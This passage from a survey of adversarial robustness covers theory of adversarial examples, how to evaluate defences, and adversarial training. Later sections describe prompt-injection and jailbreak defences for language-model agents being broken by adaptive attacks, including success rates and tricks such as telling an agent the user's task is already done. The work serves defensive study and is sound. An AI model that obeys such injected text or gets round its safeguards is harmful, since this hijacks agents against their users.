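Gorton and Lewis also compared versions of a real image network, ResNet18, with different degrees of robustness. A tool for separating overlapping features reconstructed the more robust versions more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but the measure is indirect. They could not test whether changing superposition changes robustness, because they had no way to change superposition in a real network.

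Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more exact prediction. In small linear networks, they derived the best perturbation from the arrangement of the features and compared it with the ones an attack program found. The directions were nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical and random directions score about 0. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their formula gives the best attack on any linear network of that design, with or without superposition, so a close match was to be expected. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes a similar point about the formula.

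Stevinson and colleagues' result on transfer is harder to explain in other ways. As the networks' arrangements of features became more alike, the share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98%. They also inserted a narrow layer into image classifiers to force features to overlap more, and found that successful attacks had the predicted structure, although this evidence covers only the final classification step. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, whereas Gorton and Lewis think it might be the main cause.

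Superposition and fragile features can both contribute to a model's vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment succeeded because adversarial perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features. The two accounts still seem to predict different effects of network size. If superposition is the main cause, a network with more room for features should be harder to fool when trained on the same data, other things being equal. If fragile features in the data are the main cause, the extra room shouldn't help much.

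### How many pictures count as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues offer another explanation. They started from random static, adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a cat, and repeated this many times. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, where each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, the resulting pictures varied in about 3,060 independent directions. Real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. They argue that a network's "cat" region therefore fills nearly the whole space of possible pictures, so any picture of a dog lies close to it.

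Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions. Even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions, by a measure that gives 10 for real photographs. The few regions with the fewest dimensions yielded some pictures that a person could recognise as a horse or a dog, but nearly all the other pictures looked like static.

Part of this correlation may come from the method. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny adjustment is enough to make it classify static as a cat, and the adjusted image is still mostly static, which varies in every direction. A network that is harder to fool needs a larger adjustment, which leaves less of the static. So the measured dimension may partly be a measure of vulnerability, and the experiment doesn't establish which causes which. It does show how far even the best networks are from using the concepts people use.

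### Must an accurate model be fragile?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a dataset on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong input and $d$ weak inputs. The strong input equals the label with probability $p$, say 95%, and the opposite label otherwise. Each weak input is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted towards the label by a very small amount $\eta$.

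A single weak input is almost useless, but the average of all of them predicts the label more than 99% of the time once $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who can move every input by $2\eta$ can shift all the weak inputs so that they point to the wrong label. The theorem states that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then against this attacker

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

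With $p = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 19 × 0.01, or 19%.

The reasoning is easy to follow with these numbers. The strong input is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier that makes mistakes in only 1% of all cases can be wrong in at most a fifth of those, so when the strong input and the weak ones disagree, it has to go with the weak ones at least four times in five. The attacker now reverses the weak inputs every time. The strong input is still right in 95% of cases, but the classifier follows it in at most a fifth of them, and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. (In the remaining 5% all the inputs point the wrong way, and a classifier that got some of these right would use up more of its 1% allowance than it gained.)

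A classifier can avoid the limit by ignoring the weak inputs, but then its ordinary accuracy is only 95%. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the data itself.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply that different classes are well separated in real image collections. In four standard collections, they measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest one of a different class, defined as the largest difference at any one pixel. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, while attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.031. After they removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, the smallest distance between classes was at least about three times the attack limit in all four collections.

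They also proved that separation makes a robust classifier possible. Suppose pictures from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier chooses the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a picture by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the answer stays the same. The dataset that Tsipras and colleagues constructed does not meet this condition because its noise is unbounded and the classes overlap.

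The measurements are weaker evidence than the proof, though, because almost any two examples in a space with thousands of dimensions differ a lot in at least one of them. A sample from the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass this test, even though no classifier is both accurate and robust on that data. With 10,000 weak inputs, the attacker needs to move each by only 0.06, while any two examples will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one input. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all the pictures a class could contain and that they could measure only a sample. Building the classifier in the proof would also require every possible picture of a cat, so the proof doesn't show how to learn such a classifier.

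Human vision is probably the better evidence that high robustness is possible, since people recognise the attacked pictures without difficulty. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers choose perturbations that people won't notice and compute them with full knowledge of a network's weights, which nobody can do with a brain. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people also score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use fragile features that people ignore. Robustness may therefore still reduce accuracy somewhat.

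### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of theorems is meant to show that even a perfect classifier must be vulnerable. They rely on a property of spaces with many dimensions called concentration of measure, which means that if a region fills half of such a space, nearly every point outside it is close to its edge.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi and colleagues, is the best-known example. Treat a picture as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, with one dimension for each of its numbers. Take any classifier that assigns a given class less than half of the cube, and draw a random picture from that class. As Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the result, the picture is either misclassified already or lies within straight-line distance $\varepsilon$ of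 one that gets a different label, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon} .$$

Here $U$ measures how tightly the class's pictures cluster. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over the cube and grows as they concentrate in a smaller part of it.

With $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the probability is at least 99.3%. A distance of 1 is tiny for a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, which has 150,528 numbers. It allows a typical change of about 0.0026 per number, less than one brightness step. Two random points in the same cube are about 158 apart.

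But if $U$ were 1, a typical picture of a cat would be random static. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked how far real classes are from this by fitting a box around the pictures in each class and calculating its volume. If the volume is $e^{-\lambda n}$ for pictures with $n$ numbers, then $U$ is at least $e^{\lambda n}$. In their photographs of vegetable seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. These are rough estimates, because the calculation required many altered copies of each photograph. But $\lambda$ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to apply to the attacks they studied. With the measured values, the formula gives a probability below zero, so it provides no guarantee.

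Real classifiers may still be unsafe. Pal and colleagues proved that robustness requires a class that bunches together, but the classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check whether they are for all possible pictures.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also attacked networks at four resolutions, and they report that the attacks got easier as the resolution rose. For one model on the seed photographs, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool it 90% of the time fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The total straight-line distance, however, roughly doubled, because the larger picture has 39 times as many pixels. A smaller change to each pixel but a larger change overall is also what one would expect if many small changes add up. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

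### Too little data, or too much computation

Even where a robust classifier exists, learning one may take far more examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of data, each a round cloud of random noise in $d$ dimensions. *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that ordinary learning in this setting needs a fixed number of examples however large $d$ is, while robust learning needs a number that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$. With 100 times as many dimensions, a robust model would need about 10 times as many examples.

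*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) restates the lower bound. With fewer than about this many examples, no learning method does much better than a coin toss on attacked inputs.

This result is less discouraging than the accuracy trade-off, since collecting more data would solve the problem. It also fits what Yang and colleagues found when they trained networks to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. One network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training pictures but only 44% of attacked test pictures, a gap one would expect if it had too few examples to learn from. However, the theorem assumes that the data form round clouds of noise, which real photographs do not, so it can't be used to estimate how many more examples a real model needs.

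The obstacle could also be computing time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify it, though the search may take exponentially long. They also constructed a task that has a robust classifier and that a simple linear method learns easily when robustness is not required. No efficient algorithm that uses only averages over the data can learn this task robustly, and many standard methods are of this type.

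*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result with a new task. The task is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, even though a robust classifier exists that can withstand changes about as large as the inputs themselves.

These tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising cats has the same hidden difficulty. Human vision suggests that a robust classifier can run quickly, but the theorems are about how long it takes to find one, so human vision doesn't settle the question. Computational limits might even help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) examines whether a model could be safe in practice because its adversarial examples exist but take too long to find. Adversarial examples for today's image classifiers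 are usually quick to find.

None of these theorems shows that a model for real photographs must be easy to fool. The accuracy trade-off and the geometric result depend on data unlike photographs, and the sample-size and hardness results don't rule out a robust classifier. They do show that making a model robust can be much harder than making it accurate.

### How much of this applies to language models?

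Very little of this theory covers language models. The theorems assume that an input is a list of numbers, and that an attacker can change those numbers by tiny amounts without changing the correct answer. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, and replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Jailbreaks also need not be small changes, since one may run to several pages. Many requests have no agreed right answer, and so no fixed label. The encouraging results have the same limits, because the separation argument also depends on fixed labels and a measure of distance.

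Some of the explanations may apply to language models better than the theorems do. Language models also turn their input into long lists of numbers and do a great deal of multiplying and adding. There is good reason to expect superposition in them, too. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 internal dimensions at the point where it must choose among more than 128,000 tokens. Salvatore and colleagues think it likely that, for any given next token, a vast number of gibberish texts would lead a model to produce it, and they cite work that used such texts to fool language models acting as graders. But their own measurements are on image networks. Apart from tests on toy networks, the main tests of whether superposition causes adversarial examples were also done on image networks.

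These accounts are even further from explaining prompt injection. The recruiter's model may interpret the sentence hidden in the CV correctly, but it makes the mistake of following it. An explanation would have to start from how a model learns whose instructions to follow, which a classifier that only tells cats from dogs never has to learn.

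## How can anyone tell whether a defence works?

Theory doesn't yet predict which defences will hold, so researchers mostly find out by attacking them. An attack that succeeds within the defence's stated threat model shows that the defence has failed. When an attack doesn't succeed, it can be hard to tell whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that no attack can work. A few defences come with a mathematical proof of this, within limits. For all the others, the strength of the evidence depends on how strong the attacks used to test them were.

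### Passing a test of known attacks

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested their own defence in two ways and got opposite results. The defence protects systems that answer questions by looking up documents and giving them to a language model. The attacker plants five false documents for each question. The defence screens documents as they arrive, ranks the retrieved ones by how trustworthy they seem, and compares the answers of three different language models.

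The defence cut the success rate of a published attack, used exactly as released, from 79% to 1%. The team then used their knowledge of the screening step to attack again. All 500 planted documents they tried got past it, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with about 56% with no defence. The later steps didn't make up for the failure of the first, because the three language models were all given the same false documents and so tended to give the same wrong answer.

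The toy spam filter shows how a defence can do well on one test and badly on the next. Suppose its owner collects 1,000 advertisements padded with "meeting" and "schedule", and makes the filter ignore those two words. The filter now blocks all 1,000, but the test covers only one way of padding a message. If "invoice" is also common in legitimate mail, a spammer can pad with that instead.

### What a sound test needs

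*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest guide to testing defences. It starts with the threat model, because without one a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attack must also stay within the threat model to count against a defence. If researchers claim a defence withstands changes up to a certain size, an attack that makes larger changes may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't break the defence.

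The threat model should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, but only if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system.

Next comes the adaptive attack. For an image classifier, the quantity to measure is the average loss when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture:

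$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \text{loss}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The average is easy to estimate from a few hundred pictures, but the maximum is hard to find because nobody can try every $\delta$. An attack program searches for a bad $\delta$, and a poor search makes the model look more robust than it is. Existing attack programs were tuned on older defences and may search poorly against a new one. Carlini and colleagues therefore want testers to ask why a defence might stop the usual attacks, and then build an attack that gets around that obstacle.

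Testers also need to try attacks of different kinds and run each until more computing stops helping. They should then count the model as failing on a picture if any of the attacks fools it. If one attack works on half the pictures and another works on the other half, reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, even though an attacker who tries both can fool the model on every picture.

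Athalye and colleagues list several signs that the attack used to test a defence isn't working. One is a success rate below 100% when the attacker may change a picture without limit, since the attacker could simply replace the picture. Another is that an attacker who has the model's weights does no better than one who doesn't. A tester who sees either sign should fix the attack before drawing any conclusion about the defence.

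Finally, the tester has to check normal performance, because a model that rejects every input is secure but useless. If a defence rejects suspicious inputs, the tester should also report how many harmless ones it rejects.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could still pass every item on their checklist, and they ask researchers to publish their code so that others can test defences themselves. When Athalye and colleagues tested published defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing them.

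### Image defences from 2017 to 2020

Few early defences had been tested like this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples from the first seven papers on the subject, and defeated all ten. Six did significantly worse than their designers believed even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

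One detector learned to put adversarial examples in an extra class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about it. Attacks aimed at the detector succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. On colour photographs, about which its designers had made no claims, it could catch 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of ordinary pictures.

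Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way of targeting a detector often made it look much stronger than it was. A designer could therefore honestly attempt an adaptive test and still overestimate the detector.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at a leading conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge but offered no proof. Seven of them relied on what the paper calls *obfuscated gradients*. The usual attacks follow the gradient to raise the loss, and these defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding a processing step that has no gradient or by altering each picture at random. These attacks then failed, even though adversarial examples still existed.

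Athalye and colleagues found substitutes for the missing gradients. They completely circumvented six of the seven defences that relied on their absence, reducing accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%. They partly circumvented the seventh, leaving its accuracy at 55%. The other two defences both used adversarial training. One of them, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, still classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly, and its original claims held up.

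In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. By then the designers had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves, but these were too weak.

The first two of these results can't be explained by a choice of easy targets, because Carlini and Wagner examined the earliest papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues examined every defence of one kind at one conference.

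### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that testing got worse when the field moved to language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, complained that designers usually tested their defences against a fixed list of old jailbreaks or prompt injections, or against a general-purpose attack program run with little computing power.

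The researchers attacked twelve well-known defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. These included specially worded prompts, extra training, text filters, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. For Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, it was 100%.

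In the team's automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a text, observed how the defended system responded, scored the attempt and used the result to write the next one. The table shows how these attacks affected agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a simulated set of office and travel tasks in which some of the material contains prompt injections. The fixed attack is a standard one that comes with AgentDojo.

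| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks off text by source) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
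| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against them most of the time. PIGuard held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it, so some of its apparent strength may come from blocking too much.

MELON is also a good test of Kerckhoffs' principle, because it depends on a step that the attacker doesn't know about. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

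People did better still in a public competition run by Nasr and colleagues, which had over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They beat all 40 challenges. The team could compare people with the automated search in 29 cases. The search succeeded in 69% of these, using up to 800 queries per case, while at least one person succeeded in all 29. That comparison favours the humans, since many people worked on each case and the search had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

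These results have two important gaps. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail against these in most of the chosen tasks. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. The attack also succeeded less often against agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, between 47% and 81% of the time depending on the defence. The researchers believe a bigger budget would raise those figures, but they didn't test this.

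### Are language models harder to secure, or just harder to test?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a pessimistic view in *Position*, arguing that problems with language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older problems with images. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the 2026 version is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

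They argue that jailbreaks are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. Researchers limit how much an attacker can change an image's pixels, because an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog and gets the answer "dog" has achieved nothing. Jailbreaks have no natural limit, since a harmful answer is harmful whatever the input was, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Even a successful attack is hard to define, because a user who pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it gets a dangerous output but learns nothing new about the model.

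Finding the worst-case attack is also harder for text than for images. With images, following the gradient reliably leads to an attack close to the worst case, which a defender can then train against. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, so gradients are a poor guide, and the best attacks often come from people using role-play or long conversations. Defenders can't generate those attacks automatically, so they train against the ones they know.

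Researchers commonly use another language model to grade whether an answer is harmful. These graders often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the content is useless. A defence can also get a near-perfect score by filtering its output in much the same way as the grader does. Nasr and colleagues found that their attack programs sometimes earned high scores without achieving anything, so they had to check the successes by hand. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat an experiment.

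Rando and colleagues answer several objections to their argument. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain content altogether, not judge when it is appropriate. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Another objection is that companies can add enough layers of protection to a model to make failure unlikely. They accept that this has protected users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test a complicated, secret system.

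The most direct objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true in the average case, but they think the worst case has barely improved. The distinction is fair, but it makes the subtitle an overstatement, because a model that resists most casual attacks is an improvement for most of its users.

The argument is also stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. Whether an agent emailed a stranger is a matter of fact, and AgentDojo checks such things automatically. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's goal in prompt injection is often clear, although they consider simulated environments limited. The results of Nasr and colleagues also weaken the claim about searching for attacks, because an automated search worked well against most defences when given enough computing power, though not as well as people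 did collectively.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science pick small, exact problems, like those the pixel limit once defined. They mention jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix as a possible example. Studies of real products could keep using looser definitions, as long as they demonstrate clear harm.

### What zero successes can show

Even a well-defined test leaves a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt really has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

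$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01 .$$

A defence that blocks all 300 attempts in a test could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 1%. (For $n$ attempts with no failures, this limit is roughly $3/n$.) At 1%, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, as with the imperfect monitor of an agent's requests. With 300 tries, the chance is 95%.

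Stricter requirements take many more attempts to verify. To keep the overall risk from 100 tries below 1%, the attack's success rate per try has to be below about 1 in 10,000, and showing that with 95% confidence takes roughly 30,000 attempts without a single success. Random testing is very unlikely to find much rarer failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion times, and calculate that a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

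All this assumes that the real attacker draws from the same pool of attacks as the tester. An adaptive attacker doesn't, and can succeed far more often. AgentDojo's fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. On a test of 80 cases, the number Nasr and colleagues used, a score of zero gives an upper limit of about 4%, but only for the fixed attack. Their adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases, typically needing about 58 queries when it did.

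Adaptive attackers also learn from failure, so their tries aren't independent. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is then more than 99%, compared with 63% if every try had a 1% chance. An attacker who finds a method that works can also reuse or publish it.

An average success rate can also lead to overestimating how much repeated attempts help an attacker. A rate of 1% might mean that one task in a hundred is always vulnerable and the rest never are. Attacking the same safe task 100 times would then gain nothing, but an attacker who can choose the task could pick the vulnerable one.

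A low success rate per attempt still has some value. In one challenge of the human competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. Someone who tries once is very unlikely to succeed. But if 500 independent submissions each have a 0.4% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

### One attack in thousands of wordings

Developers often harden an agent by having an automated tool attack it, keeping every attack that works and training the agent on the collection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment in which a larger collection mostly didn't make the agent safer.

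They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith looked much more effective. It succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. On Llama-8B, PISmith was only slightly ahead.

The team then trained each model on each collection in two ways, either by having it imitate correct behaviour or by rewarding it for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker. They tested the resulting agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in the training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. Its last column is for a third tool, which the team built.

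| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reward | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's, but the numbers are small. The widest gap is 19 tasks against 11, and two equally vulnerable agents would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in ten. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. So the experiment is better evidence that a larger collection may not help than that it does harm.

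The percentages come from a stress test of known weak spots. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the team picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. But the team calculated a separate rate for each attack and took the highest, so if different attacks hijacked different tasks, an attacker who tried all three would succeed more often than the table suggests.

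He and colleagues think the explanation is repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by using that trick everywhere. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's creators had already found that the tool could satisfy a variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

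To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then condensed the descriptions into a short list of techniques. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each tool's list explained a set of attacks from elsewhere. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stalled or fell early, even as both tools kept collecting attacks. A language model assigned the scores, and the team hasn't compared them with human grades.

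Their own tool earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that isn't yet on the list. It reached about 0.6 on the same scale, collected the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), and produced the most resistant agent in all four settings. So a large collection can be good if it is varied. The collections also differed in other ways, and He and colleagues don't claim that variety is the whole explanation.

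The complete PIPETTE system adds its own training method. Two automated searches, with about 250 attempts per task, hijacked its agents on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model and the search. Even the best result, 0 out of 40, is compatible with a true hijacking rate of about 7%. The attacker was also fairly weak, since it used a small language model to write its attacks and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE.

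Two teams' tests of Meta-SecAlign show how much the attacker's strength matters. The stronger of He and colleagues' two searches hijacked a Meta-SecAlign agent on 12.5% of tasks. Nasr and colleagues, who used the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro to write their attacks, succeeded 96% of the time. They attacked a larger version of the model on a different selection of tasks, so the attacker's strength may not explain the whole gap. But PIPETTE's creators have not yet tested it against an attacker that strong.

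## How far can a trained model be made to resist hostile inputs?

Training can make an image classifier much harder to fool. On the most widely used test, an undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong, while the best defended one gets about a quarter wrong. Some defenses are mathematically guaranteed to work, but only against very small changes to the picture. For programs that play games, control robots or answer questions in text, the methods are less settled and the results more mixed.

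### Training against an attacker

The most successful method is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between an attacker who controls the perturbation $\delta$ and a developer who controls the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \text{loss}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

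The inner part looks for the most damaging change to each training picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make even that change do little harm. In practice, a program repeats these steps for one batch of pictures after another:

1. Move each picture to a random point within the limit $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, and move every pixel a small step that way.
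3. Trim any change that exceeds the limit, then go back to step 2 a set number of times.
4. Update the weights as in ordinary training, but on the attacked pictures with their correct labels.

For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and their attack program made its changes in seven steps of 2. The program has to attack every training batch anew because the model's weights have changed since the previous batch.

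In a linear model, the worst attack that changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ is known exactly. It lowers the correct class's score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$ at each pixel, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight. If pixel $i$ is on average brighter by $\eta_i$ in pictures of the correct class, its weight adds about $w_i\eta_i$ to the score. When $\eta_i$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the attack subtracts more than the pixel adds, and training against the attack tends to push the weight towards zero. The model therefore stops relying on the faint patterns that made it fragile and loses whatever accuracy they provided.

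Nobody can compute exactly the worst change to an input for a deep network, so a gradient-based search might miss it. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different changes, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks won't find a much worse change, though a rare one that they don't reach could still exist.

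Training on the attacked pictures also might not lower the worst-case loss, since the attacker will respond to the new weights. Danskin's theorem implies that it does if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

The strength of the attack used in training matters a good deal. A network trained against an attack that took only one large step learned to handle that attack's narrow range of perturbations but had no resistance to the multi-step version. Network size mattered too. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack gave every picture the same label.

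The best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly and 45.8% of attacked ones. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on ordinary pictures.

### The leaderboard since 2017

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A fixed set of attacks is a poor test of many defences, so the leaderboard restricts which models it accepts. A model generally must have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no search of its own while classifying. The leaderboard also records the result of any stronger attack that outsiders find.

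These are some of the CIFAR-10 results as they stood in April 2026, for changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, as published in 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| With extra unlabelled pictures (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| With 50 million synthetic pictures (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
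| With 300 million synthetic pictures (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The second row is somewhat encouraging because, after years of stronger attacks, the original method's robust accuracy is less than two percentage points below the figure first reported. Later gains came largely from more data, which fits the theory that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning.

Another 2024 model, MeanSparse, at first appeared to beat the record with 75.28%. An attack adapted to its added processing step lowered that to 73.10%, so the record stayed at 73.71%. There is more room for improvement on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and a best RobustBench figure of 42.66%.

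### Would more computing power be enough?

The record holder comes from a study of exactly this question. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality. They then fitted a formula of a kind that language-model developers use to plan training:

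$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$L$ is the loss, which here mixes performance on ordinary and attacked pictures. $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. (The team added terms for how realistic the synthetic pictures were.)

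The formula was useful in the short run. It implied that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more data with the same computing budget, beat it by about one point.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The record model needed a little over $10^{21}$ operations. Extrapolating across that many orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and the predictions assume today's training methods. The researchers conclude that better algorithms are needed.

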